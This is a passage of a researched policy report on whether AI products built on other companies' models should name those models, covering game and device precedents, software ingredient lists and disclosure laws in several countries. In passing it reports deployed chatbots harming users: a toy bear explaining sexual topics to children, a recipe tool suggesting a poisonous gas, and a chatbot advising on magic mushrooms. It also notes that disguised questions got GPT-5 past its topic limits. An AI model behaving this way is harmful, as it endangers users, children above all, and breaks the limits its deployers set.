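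Bias is a better reason for disclosure, at least for some products. A model may give slanted answers on subjects its developer's government considers sensitive. Companies reply that they fine-tune models for narrow tasks, such as processing refunds, where politics hardly arises. Capelouto also cites studies showing that developers can undo the censorship in open-weight models, but fine-tuning does not always do so. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes a Ugandan chatbot fine-tuned from Qwen that still repeated the Chinese government's preferred accounts and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. That chatbot discussed public affairs, so it is weak evidence about refund tools. The finding about insecure code is more troubling for narrow products, because coding tools are made to write code. Nobody has shown that Composer 2 has this fault, and Cursor's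 extensive retraining might have removed it. But Robinson's figure of a quarter measures computing, not how much of the base model's behaviour remains.

The model's name could also help people find known faults. A corporate buyer who learned that an assistant ran on Llama-3.3 could look up that model's poor results in Lei and colleagues' test of off-topic questions. The name would have to be precise, because "OpenAI's technology" covers many models and "Claude Sonnet" is a series with several versions. The buyer would still need to test the finished product, since the product maker's filters and training may have fixed the fault or added new ones.

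A related argument concerns recalls. If researchers find a serious fault in a model, someone has to work out which products contain it. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer knows which accounts use it and can repair or withdraw it. Nobody has a full list of the products that use an open-weight model because, as the House chairmen point out, a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products. Makers of products based on open-weight models therefore have the strongest reason to record which models they used. A regulator or business customer could act on that record, but a shopper could do little except stop using the chatbot. Even a company that knows about a fault may need time to act. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months.

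A company may reasonably worry that naming its model will hurt its reputation, but that does not make the name a trade secret. Companies may object that a rival could learn something about their costs or methods from their choice of model. But Kayak and Hilton answered when a journalist asked which model they used, and Cursor eventually named its base model and published a detailed account of its training, without giving away the data or the finished model. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor had other reasons for its initial silence, including its reputation as an AI research company and the political sensitivity of Chinese technology.

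Amit Jain, who runs the AI company Luma AI, told Capelouto that full transparency would be "impossible to implement". One reason is that a single reply may involve several models, such as a cheap one that sorts the question and a stronger one that answers it. Labelling every reply would be awkward, and most customers would ignore the labels. Listing all the models in use on a web page would be much easier. DoorDash told Congress how many Chinese model families it had deployed above a set cost, so a large company can evidently keep track. A small shop that buys its chatbot would have to get the list from its supplier.

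Frequent model changes are a more serious difficulty. A maker may switch models to save money or try two at once on different customers, and a printed label would soon be wrong. A dated web page could stay accurate if the maker updated it whenever a model changed. Business customers such as NEDA may find an explanation of what a change does more useful than the new model's name. Outsiders would still need a way to check the page, as the dispute over FoloToy's menu showed.

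Together, these arguments support giving regulators and business buyers the model's precise, current name, because they can test a product or demand changes. The case for showing the name to every shopper is weaker, although a company could easily tell those who ask.

### What the name reveals about latent capabilities

A well-known model name gives users some idea of what the model can do. Someone who learns that Kayak's assistant runs on an OpenAI model can guess that the model can write code or discuss medicine. Visitors to the Watsonville car dealership could guess the same from the words "Powered by ChatGPT". Most people would learn nothing from a less familiar name such as Kimi K2.5, and even programmers could not tell from the name "Composer 2" that the model had begun as a general-purpose one.

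The model's name does not show which of these abilities a user can reach through the product. Capelouto found Kayak's assistant much more willing to chat than Hilton's, but both run on models that can discuss almost anything, so the difference probably comes largely from the companies' own restrictions. A product's abilities also depend on the tools its maker connects. Composer 2 can edit files, run commands and search the web because Cursor gave it tools for those jobs. Without such tools, Kimi K2.5 in a shop's chat window could explain how to delete a file but not delete it.

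Customers would learn more from a description of the product than from the name of its model. Kayak could say that its assistant sometimes answers questions unrelated to travel and that nobody has checked those answers. It could also say whether the assistant can change a booking without asking first. Kayak could find out most of this by testing its own assistant, and travellers would find the description useful even if they had never heard of OpenAI.

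## Hidden game content, a hidden microphone and software ingredient lists

Many companies before Kayak have left something out of a product description. In 2004 Rockstar Games and its parent company, Take-Two Interactive, released the video game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* with an interactive sex scene still in its code. Rockstar had disabled the scene, so players could not reach it in normal play.

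The companies had submitted the game to the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), the American industry body that assigns age ratings, without mentioning the scene or the unused images on the disc that could make female characters appear nude. The ESRB rated the game M, for players aged 17 and over. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006), the ESRB's published rules did not then require companies to disclose content that players could reach only by modifying the code.

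### The Hot Coffee program

The PC version came out on 7 June 2005. Two days later, enthusiasts posted a program called Hot Coffee that unlocked the scene. Its author, whom Out-Law names as Wildenborg, said it merely cleared a "censor flag", a setting in the game's code. Players had seen the outside of a girlfriend's house and heard suggestive noises, but once the flag was cleared, the explicit scene played as part of the normal game. Console owners could eventually reach it too, but they had to install special software, enter cheat codes, and either alter their console or add hardware.

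On 20 July the ESRB withdrew the M rating. Rockstar said it had never intended players to reach the scene, but the ESRB (2005) concluded that the undisclosed content and the wide distribution of Hot Coffee had seriously undermined the rating. Shops could relabel their copies "Adults Only" or exchange them for a version without the scene. Most chose not to sell the relabelled game. Take-Two (2005) stopped making the original version and lowered its financial forecasts, and in September it released an M-rated version without the scene.

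The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then accused the companies of deceiving buyers. They had advertised the M rating without disclosing unrated content that could change it, and the FTC thought many buyers, especially parents, would have wanted to know about that content. Its order required the companies to disclose, on packaging and in advertisements, any content relevant to a game's rating, unless they had already disclosed it to the rating body. It also required them to set up a system for reviewing all of a game's content before submitting the game for a rating.

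The order became final in July 2006 without a fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Take-Two Says FTC Approves Settlement* (2006). The Washington Times (2006) reported that future violations could cost up to $11,000 each and quoted lawmakers' complaints that the FTC had done too little, too late. The order had the usual 20-year term, so it has probably expired.

The FTC acted even though the companies had apparently followed the ESRB's disclosure rules, but its case relied on the rating they had advertised. A seller of AI products who makes a specific promise runs a similar risk. Curio told parents that its toys did not discuss adult themes, so a toy that did would contradict that claim. FoloToy promised much less about Kumma, so a regulator would have had to argue that selling a teddy bear implies it is suitable for children.

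### Few buyers claimed compensation

Buyers also sued, and in a November 2007 settlement the companies agreed to pay between $1.025 million and $2.75 million in total, with $5 to $35 for each offended buyer, according to Courthouse News. GamesIndustry.biz's *Lawyers shocked at lack of Hot Coffee claimants* reported 2,676 claims. Even at $35 each, those claims would have come to less than $94,000. Few people will look for an old receipt to claim such a small sum, so the low number of claims is weak evidence that most players did not mind the scene.

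In July 2008 Judge Shirley Kram refused to let the buyers settle as a single class, because their individual circumstances mattered more than the issues they shared. So no court decided whether the companies owed buyers anything. According to The Escapist, Take-Two's chief executive, Ben Feder, said he believed the company would have won, because consumers had used third-party tools to reach content that was normally inaccessible.

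People who object to an AI product's latent capabilities but have not been harmed by them would probably face the same difficulty. Each might have to show that they relied on the product's description and would have acted differently had they known more.

### Remove it or disclose it

The ESRB immediately changed its rules to require publishers to remove pertinent content from the disc or disclose it, even if they never meant players to reach it. The board also asked them to check every game they had launched since 1 September 2004 and report any hidden content by 9 January 2006, according to Game Developer.

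The rule still applies to games sold in shops. The ESRB's *Ratings Process* describes a questionnaire about violence, sex, language, gambling and other matters, and a video that must include the game's most extreme content. Publishers must also disclose "locked out" content if it could affect the rating. The board's testers may play the game after release, and a publisher that hides something can be fined up to $1 million.

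Take-Two deleted the scene because most shops would not sell the game under an accurate label, Adults Only. Naming the model in an AI product's terms of use would not put similar pressure on the product's maker unless shops or regulators acted on the disclosure.

Like the censor flag, the restrictions on an AI product leave the underlying ability in place. But Hot Coffee's users had to install a program to reach the scene, while many chatbots go off topic in response to a plain question. Rockstar also knew what the scene contained because its own staff had made it, and it could delete the scene without damaging the rest of the game. The maker of a recipe app cannot delete everything unrelated to food from its model.

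### The microphone in Nest Guard

Nest Guard was the hub of Google's Nest Secure home alarm system. According to 9to5Google, the original listing in Google's online shop included motion, proximity and tamper detection but no microphone. On 4 February 2019 Google announced that owners could talk to its voice assistant through the hub, which meant that the hubs already in their homes contained microphones.

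Google said that day that it had included the microphone with such features in mind and had not used it before, according to Sophos. Two weeks later it told Business Insider that leaving the microphone out of the specifications was "an error on our part", a statement also published by Fortune (2019). Google told The Washington Post that the microphone worked only if the owner switched it on and could also support later features such as detecting broken glass.

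Three US senators asked Google when it had learned that the microphone was undisclosed and whether any outsider had used it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Leaders Seek Answers on Google Nest Undisclosed Microphones*. Alarm owners could not easily check Google's assurances. In May 2019, Google promised to list every camera, microphone and environmental or activity sensor in its connected home devices, "whether or not they're enabled". The Ambient's *Google sets out its new policies* covered the promise at the time, and Digital Trends later wrote that it was probably a response to the undisclosed microphone in the Nest Guard.

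Nest Guard is in one respect a closer precedent for a general-purpose model than *San Andreas* is. The sex scene had fixed content, but a microphone can serve many purposes, including some that its maker has not yet thought of. Google could easily have listed the microphone, even though it could not have listed every future use, and buyers would have understood that the device might be able to overhear them. Most people would get no comparable warning from the name of an AI model.

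A maker could still follow the principle of listing parts that are switched off. For an AI product, this would mean listing the model and every tool connected to it, even tools the maker has disallowed in the system prompt. If the makers of the AgentBuilder apps with an unnecessary map service had written such a list, they might have noticed the service themselves.

The U.S. Congress has considered a similar rule for hardware. The *Informing Consumers about Smart Devices Act*, which the House passed on 29 April 2025, would require manufacturers to disclose before purchase whether an internet-connected consumer product contains a camera or microphone. The FTC would enforce it. The bill was still on the Senate's calendar in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Informing Consumers about Smart Devices Act*.

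The bill exempts phones, laptops and anything else that a buyer would reasonably expect to have a camera or microphone. Kumma would probably be exempt, since buyers would expect a toy that holds conversations to have a microphone. The exemption limits disclosure to features that buyers wouldn't expect, which would be a sensible approach for AI too. Companies wouldn't need to disclose that a chatbot can hold a conversation, but users of Google Translate had less reason to expect it to answer their questions.

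### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, including the components inside those components. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging component that thousands of products used. Many organisations did not know which of their products contained Log4j and had to search. With an SBOM for each product, they could have looked it up.

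CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* sets out what a software ingredient list should contain. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published it in July 2026 with agencies from 13 other countries. The list should have eight entries for each component: its name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, relationship to other components, hash, and the method used to calculate the hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. The code changes if the file does, so a buyer can use it to check that a component is the one listed. Nine more entries describe the list itself, such as who compiled it and when.

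CISA wants the list to be complete enough for a buyer to conclude that a flaw in an unlisted component does not affect the product. Where information is missing, the list's author should say whether they don't know it or are withholding it. Each new version of the software should have its own list. That last rule would have helped NEDA if Cass's list had shown the new generative component in Tessa.

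These lists go mainly to regulators and organisations that buy software. Since 2023, American law has required companies seeking FDA authorisation for an internet-capable medical device to give the agency an SBOM. The FDA recommends that they also share it with the device's users, who are usually hospitals. The requirement would not have helped with Tessa, which the FDA did not review.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network. Manufacturers must include a software bill of materials (SBOM) in their technical documentation, and it must list at least the components that the product uses directly. Authorities can ask to see the SBOM, but manufacturers do not have to publish it. An internet-connected talking toy falls under the Act, but its SBOM may not have to include a model running on another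 company's servers, because the Act counts remote software as part of a product only if the manufacturer developed it or was responsible for its development.

CISA states that organisations with SBOMs respond to new flaws significantly faster, but gives no figures. SBOMs do little unless someone uses them, which usually requires software that compares them with databases of known flaws. A parent with an SBOM for a teddy bear would have several pages of component names and no obvious way to use them.

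### Ingredient lists for AI

CISA's 2026 document applies to AI software but adds no entries specific to it. Two common formats for SBOMs, SPDX and CycloneDX, already have fields for AI models and datasets. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a fuller set of 50 entries for AI systems.

| Subject | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | 10 | Its author, date and version |
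| The whole system | 9 | Components, data flows, intended area of use |
| Models | 13 | Name, version, producer, licence, description |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, content, sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and hardware |
| Security | 4 | Filters, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, time in service |

This is close to the "AI bill of materials" that the House committee chairmen recommended in November. The description of a model should name any earlier model that its developer fine-tuned or imitated. A list for Cursor's Composer 2 would have included Kimi K2.5, and customers would not have needed a developer to inspect the traffic to find out. The entry for data flows should include any outside service the system calls, so a shop could see whether its chatbot sends customers' words to another company.

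The guidance is voluntary and too recent for anyone to know whether it will change what sellers do. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts the guidance with parallel duties in the EU's AI Act, which bind companies once they take effect.

Checking the list would be difficult for many products. If a product uses an open-weight model, a buyer who has the model file can compare its hash with the one on the list. But if the product uses a model through its provider's online service, the maker never has the file, and the G7 group tells whoever writes the list to record the hash as unknown. Even if an AI ingredient list for Kumma had named GPT-5.1, outsiders could not have confirmed it.

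Only one of the 50 entries, the model's description, is supposed to include its capabilities. The examples for that entry include the model's intended use and known weaknesses, but the group does not explain how an author should list everything else the model can do. The group also considered a separate entry for how independently a system can act, which would help a buyer judge the damage a compromised system might cause. It decided against this for now, partly because countries may handle the subject in other ways, such as safety rules.

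### Why nobody can list a model's capabilities

Researchers cannot work out everything a model will do by reading its weights, even though the weights are as easy to list as the files on a game disc. Anyone can download Kimi K2.5 and count its weights. GPT-4o composed Kumma's explanation of "kink" during the conversation. Nobody at OpenAI wrote it, and it was not stored in a file for a user to unlock.

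Makers therefore have to learn what a model can do mostly by testing it, and they can test only a tiny share of possible inputs. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible inputs of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try, and a conversation can run to thousands of tokens.

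Testers can use a sample to estimate how often a product gives bad replies. If it does so for a proportion *p* of users' questions, the chance of seeing no bad replies in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after 3,000 tests without a bad reply, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an assistant as busy as Airbnb's, with 80,000 exchanges a day, could give 80 bad replies daily. The estimate also assumes that the test questions resemble what users ask, so it doesn't apply to someone trying to provoke bad replies.

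A refusal during testing does not prove that the model lacks the ability either. GPT-5, for example, answered far more off-topic questions once Lei and colleagues had disguised them. CISA's principle that a buyer can rely on what is missing from a list therefore does not work for capabilities. A maker's list may omit medical advice only because the testers' questions failed to elicit it.

Even with conventional software, programmers cannot predict everything their programs will do. Log4j's flaw went unnoticed for years in code that anyone could read. An SBOM would have shown only that a product contained Log4j, so it should not be treated as a full account of a product's behaviour. But *San Andreas* needed prepared animations and code to show the scene, and once Rockstar removed them, the Hot Coffee mod could no longer unlock it. A model uses the same weights to produce a recipe and a dangerous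 dose, so its developer has no separate files to remove. The developer can train the model not to give the dose, but cannot be sure that no wording will elicit it.

The ESRB's current method is more useful for AI than its rule about removing content. The board asks publishers only about subjects that matter for a rating. A toymaker could answer a similar questionnaire about sex, drugs, weapons and self-harm. Its answers would be less certain than a game publisher's, so it should also state how it tested the toy and for how long. Kumma was usually cautious early in a conversation, so a toymaker that asked only a few questions could honestly have reported finding no problem.

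The board also adds a "Users Interact" notice to a game's rating when players can talk to each other online, because no publisher can review in advance what strangers will say. A talking toy could carry a similar notice to parents that nobody has checked its replies beforehand. Pak'nSave's recipe tool already had a notice like this, but the tool still gave customers a recipe for a poisonous gas.

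## Laws that require a product to name its model or say it uses AI

Pak'nSave chose to tell customers that nobody reviewed its recipes, but some countries require certain disclosures by law. China's rule is the strictest. *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires generative AI apps and features already on the market to display the name of the model they use and its official number. The maker can put these in a prominent place or on the product's details page. The regulator had set out this rule by April 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

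### China's filing numbers

A company gets the official number through one of two procedures. If it offers its own model to the public, it files with the national regulator. If its app calls a model that someone has already filed, it registers with a local office. Most single-purpose products would take the second route. By the end of October 2026, China had 1,245 filings and 955 registrations. Local offices added 224 of those registrations in September and October.

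A shop's help chat may not need a filing number. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) require filing only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". A chatbot that tells individual customers where their parcels are does not obviously have either, though a regulator could read the phrase broadly. The measures exclude tools that a company does not offer to the public.

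Authorities first respond to breaches of the measures with warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the fault. They can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct the fault or the case is serious. The duty to display the model's name appears in the regulator's notices, not in the measures, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that registered properly but did not display the name.

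The regulator pursues companies that skip the procedure. In a campaign that began in April 2026, officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The faults included missing filings, weak content filters and unlabelled AI-generated material, but Xinhua does not give separate figures for each. Huawei also added a check of filings and labels to its app store. This may work better than a warning because it can block an unregistered app before anyone downloads it.

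A filing number partly solves the problem with Kumma's menu, which named a model that outsiders could not confirm. A customer can look up the number in the regulator's public list to check that the model exists and has been through the official procedure, but the list does not show whether the product sends its requests to that model.

China's 2023 measures also require providers to disclose the people, occasions and uses their service is meant for. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025. It adds that users must be able to easily find the service's limitations and a summary of its models. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the filing process. The American researchers who published an English translation doubt that China can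 enforce the standard's stricter parts.

One of the standard's suggested tests checks whether a specialised model keeps to its field. Testers prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, health and gender. The developer of a specialised model may leave subjects outside its field out of the questions to answer, but must then include them in the questions to refuse. A model built only for recipes would then have to refuse questions about history. The standard also calls for a new safety assessment after any important model update, which might have caught the change to Tessa.

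### South Korea's advance notice

South Korea requires much less. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, places transparency duties on generative AI and on "high-impact" AI, a category for sensitive uses such as health care (Eichen, *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*). A business must tell users in advance that its product or service uses either kind, but it does not have to name the model. A label on the product is enough, according to CCIA (2025), a technology trade group that commented on the draft decree.

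According to the law firm Shin & Kim, no notice is needed if the product's name, exterior, on-screen text or output already makes the use of generative AI apparent. A teddy bear sold as an "AI friend" would probably qualify, as would the Watsonville car dealership's chat window, which carried the words "Powered by ChatGPT".

A business that fails to give notice risks a fine of up to 30 million won (about $21,000), according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). That is a small sum for a large company. The International Trade Administration, a U.S. government agency, reports that South Korea is generally deferring fines and investigations for at least a year, so hardly any business is likely to pay the fine yet.

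Even this short notice has confused companies. 조 (2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries about the Act by late September 2026, 212 of them about the transparency duty. Some of those 212 were probably about a separate duty to label AI-generated content, which is harder to apply than a notice on a box.

Between 22 June and 3 August, members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would have AI developers add machine-readable marks to AI output and the businesses using their models add visible labels. Another would make companies decide in advance what an AI agent is allowed to do. Those limits could prevent some of the behaviour that a label would only warn about, though users might never see them.

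### The EU's notice to users and documents for makers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for what users and product makers must be told. Under Article 50, the maker of a system that talks to people must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI by the time they first interact with it. The maker can omit the notice if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. Most adults who open a window labelled "virtual assistant" would probably realise they are dealing with AI, but a three-year-old talking to a toy bear might not. Under the Act's introductory text, makers should take children's needs into account.

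Article 50 and the EU's powers to penalise providers of general-purpose models both began to apply in August 2026 (이 and 남, 2026, *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*). The 2026 amendments postponed other parts of the Act but kept the 2 August start date for the chatbot notice. However, they gave makers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect.

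Article 53 requires the model provider to give product makers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. This includes the tasks the model is intended for, the kinds of system it can go into, its licence and the maximum size of its inputs. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

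Users do not see these documents. A shop that buys a chatbot has no right to them under Article 53 either, because the model's developer must give them only to companies that build the model into a system. The shop would have to ask its supplier. Many free, open-source models are exempt from this duty, so a product maker who downloads one may get only what its developer chooses to publish.

Breaking either article can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the limits under Article 50 are lower for small companies. South Korea's penalties are much smaller. A company can comply with both articles without telling customers which model produced an answer.

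### State chatbot laws in the United States

No federal law in the United States requires a general notice that a chatbot is AI, and state laws differ on when they require one. California's 2019 bot law prohibits using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A company does not violate the law if it clearly discloses the bot or has no intent to mislead. Maine's 2025 law requires a notice if a chatbot used in trade might lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, regardless of the company's intent.

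In Utah, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must say so if the consumer clearly asks. Each violation carries a fine of up to $2,500. For a product built on Claude, the law's main effect is to add a penalty, because Anthropic already trains Claude not to deny being an AI.

New York and California require more of companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. It excludes systems that a business uses solely for customer service, and California's 2025 law excludes bots used "only for customer service".

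These exemptions depend on what the business uses the bot for, even if the bot can do much more. Chipotle used Pepper for customer service, so Pepper would probably have kept its exemption even while it was writing Python. But the same California law exempts a bot in a video game only if it cannot discuss self-harm, mental health or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation unrelated to the game, so a game studio has to restrict what its bot can say to qualify.

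The difference is defensible for a chatbot that tracks parcels, since few people become attached to one. It is harder to defend for a shopping assistant that has a name and a personality and remembers earlier conversations. A customer could come to treat the assistant as a companion, and the company could still say it used the assistant only for customer service.

### California's training-data law

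California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers that make a generative AI system available to the public to post a summary of the data used to train it. The summary must include where the data came from, whether it contained copyrighted material or personal information, and how it served the system's purpose. The law sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

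Adapting someone else's model can make a company a developer. The law covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for public use, meaning they update it in a way that materially changes its functionality or performance, and fine-tuning can qualify. Pinterest fine-tuned Qwen on its own data, so it would probably have to describe that data for any resulting assistant it offers to Californians.

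AB 2013 applies less clearly to a shop chatbot that consists only of a system prompt. Its maker arguably "designs" an AI system, which makes it a developer, but it has trained nothing and so has no training data to report. The duty covers data that the developer itself used, so even a company that fine-tunes a model could describe its own data without naming the underlying model. AB 2013 therefore would not clearly have required Cursor to mention Kimi.

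### The federal bill and a shop's chatbot

Three members of Congress introduced a bill in March 2026 that addresses this gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, would have the FTC write rules requiring companies to publish information about a foundation model's training data, intended purposes, foreseen limitations and test results. If a model is "derived from or built upon" another, including through an online connection known as an API, its company would have to link to the original model's disclosures and publish information about any significant changes it made.

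Whether this clause reaches a shop chatbot depends on two definitions. The duty applies to a "covered entity", which is a company that provides use of, or services from, a foundation model meeting any one of these tests:

- It performs well at tasks that could seriously endanger security, public health, consumers or civil rights, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It has more than 10 million monthly users, counting those who reach it through other companies.
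- People download it more than 10 million times a month.
- Its training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

The tests for a covered entity are based on the model, regardless of the company's size. Read literally, they would cover a corner shop if its help chat ran on a model with 10 million users worldwide. Another provision directs the FTC to publish advice for "downstream deployers" that are not covered entities. The drafters evidently expected some deployers to fall outside the definition, but these could be those using smaller models.

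The second definition helps the shop more. The link is required when one foundation *model* builds on another, and a maker who only writes a system prompt has not created a second model. The shop's chat sends its requests to the original model. Under the bill, a model remains a foundation model when a company adds safeguards to block unsafe uses, so restricting a model does not take it outside the definition, but it does not create a second model either.

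A chatbot that only adds a prompt probably falls outside the link clause. The reference to APIs is the best argument for including the shop, because most shop chatbots use one, but developers can also fine-tune a model through an API, so the phrase still has a purpose on the narrower reading. A fine-tuned chatbot might fall within the clause, unless the training narrowed the model so much that it was no longer "designed for generality of output".

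Under the literal reading, if the shop were a covered entity without a model of its own, it could also have to make full disclosures about the original model, including training data it has never seen. Congress is unlikely to want that, and the FTC's rules could prevent it.

Composer 2 fits the clause better, since Cursor trained it as a new model from Kimi K2.5. But the bill exempts any "fully open-source" model without defining the term. If Kimi qualified, there might be no disclosures for Cursor to link to. Kimi may not qualify, because its licence requires large products to display the model's name.

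### What the laws leave out

| Law | What a company must disclose | Who must disclose it | Who receives it | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's display rule | Model name and official number | Maker of the app | Anyone viewing the app or its details page | Unclear for a missing name alone |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Use of generative or high-impact AI | Business offering the product | Users, in advance | Up to 30 million won |
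| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That the user is dealing with AI | Product maker | Users | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | The model's intended tasks, capabilities and limits | Model provider | Product makers | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Utah's AI law | That the user is dealing with AI | Business selling to consumers | Consumers who ask | Up to $2,500 per violation |
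| New York's companion law | That the user is dealing with AI | Operator of the companion | Users, every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California's AB 2013 | Summary of training data | Anyone who builds or substantially modifies the system | The public | None stated |
| H.R. 8094 (proposed) | Link to the original model's disclosures | Company whose model builds on another | The public | FTC civil penalties |

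None of these laws requires a seller to tell users what else the model inside a product can do. Article 53 requires model providers to give information about a model's capabilities to product makers, but not to users. China's rules require providers to tell users what a service is suitable for and what its limits are. A product maker could comply by writing that a recipe app is for recipes and may make mistakes. It would not have to add that the app also answers medical questions.

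H.R. 8094 would bring the public closest to knowing what questions a product will answer. It would require disclosures about how a model handles questions on health, weapons and several other subjects, if it answers them. A user who followed a link from a recipe app could learn that the underlying model discusses medicine, but not whether the app's own restrictions block such questions. Under the more likely reading of the bill, the app would not have to provide the link.

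Lawmakers could hardly demand a complete list of a model's capabilities, but they could require makers to answer a questionnaire like the ESRB's.

### Whether notices help users

Telling people they are dealing with a machine can change what they do. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as experienced staff, but disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. Customers who were told became curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable.

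The customers cared about the information, which is an argument for giving it to them. But they may not have been better off for having it, because the offer was the same either way and some may have turned down something they wanted. The experiment is also old, and people who now use chatbots every day might react less strongly.

A notice may do little to protect someone from bad advice. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on public policy. Participants saw a label naming AI as the author, a label naming a human expert, or no label. Most of those who saw a label believed it, but the messages were about equally persuasive in every group. Policy arguments differ from advice about drug doses, so the result may not fully apply, but it suggests that telling users AutoRabit's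 chatbot was AI would not have made its advice on magic mushrooms much safer.

China lets makers put the model's name on a details page, where few customers may look. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. But a regulator or journalist would look at the details page and could act on what they found.

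Companies have some reason not to disclose their use of AI if the law allows it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI for work. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use. The experiments concerned people's work, not product labels, but Cursor's experience with Kimi was similar. A law that requires every seller to disclose reduces the disadvantage to any one seller of doing so.

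All this research concerns notices about AI in general. It is weak evidence about the value of a model's name.

### The free-speech objection

In the United States, companies can argue that a compulsory disclosure violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Lamo and Calo, in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), raise a related concern about laws that make every bot identify itself. To enforce such a law against an anonymous account, officials may have to find out who runs it, and some of those people will have good reasons to stay anonymous. This is a serious concern for political speech on social media, but it hardly applies to a shop's help chat, because the page already names the owner.

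Defenders of these laws usually cite *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising. The requirement must reasonably relate to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and must not be too burdensome. A short notice that a sales chatbot is AI easily meets this standard because it is true and some customers would otherwise be misled.

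Requiring a shop to name its model is harder to justify. The name is factual, but leaving it out does not obviously deceive a customer who already knows the chatbot is AI. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), a federal appeals court blocked a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. Vermont had not claimed the milk was unsafe, and the court held that consumers' curiosity was not a strong enough reason to compel the label. A state that wanted shops to name their models would do better to cite security faults or product recalls.

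A later case, *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), is more favourable to disclosure. Another federal appeals court upheld country-of-origin labels on meat and accepted that the government could validly require disclosure for reasons other than preventing deception. The Trump administration could cite that decision if it made companies disclose their use of Chinese models. A company might reply that the origin of a model has become politically controversial in a way that the origin of meat was not.

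Longer disclosures are harder to defend in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the requirement forced the companies to give opinions on contested subjects. H.R. 8094 would require companies to describe a model's foreseen risks, which involves more judgement than stating its name and might draw the same objection.

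xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has already challenged California's AB 2013. It argued in a lawsuit filed in December 2025 that the law compelled speech and gave away trade secrets about its training data. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. The trade-secret argument has some force for data that a company spent heavily to collect, but a high-level summary may reveal little that a competitor could use. It would be weaker still against a rule that required only a model's name.

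President Trump also took up the objection in December 2025, when he ordered the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. An order cannot repeal a state law, and courts would decide whether a particular notice violates the First Amendment. A plain notice that a chatbot is AI is the most likely to be upheld, though it gives customers the least information about what the product might do.

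## When the supplier of a component is liable in American law

If a toy that uses AI harms a child, the family would usually sue the toymaker first, because it sold the toy. Whether they could also recover from the company that supplied the model depends on rules that American courts developed for parts such as valves, engines and factory presses. A notice that the toy uses AI does not settle who must pay for the harm.

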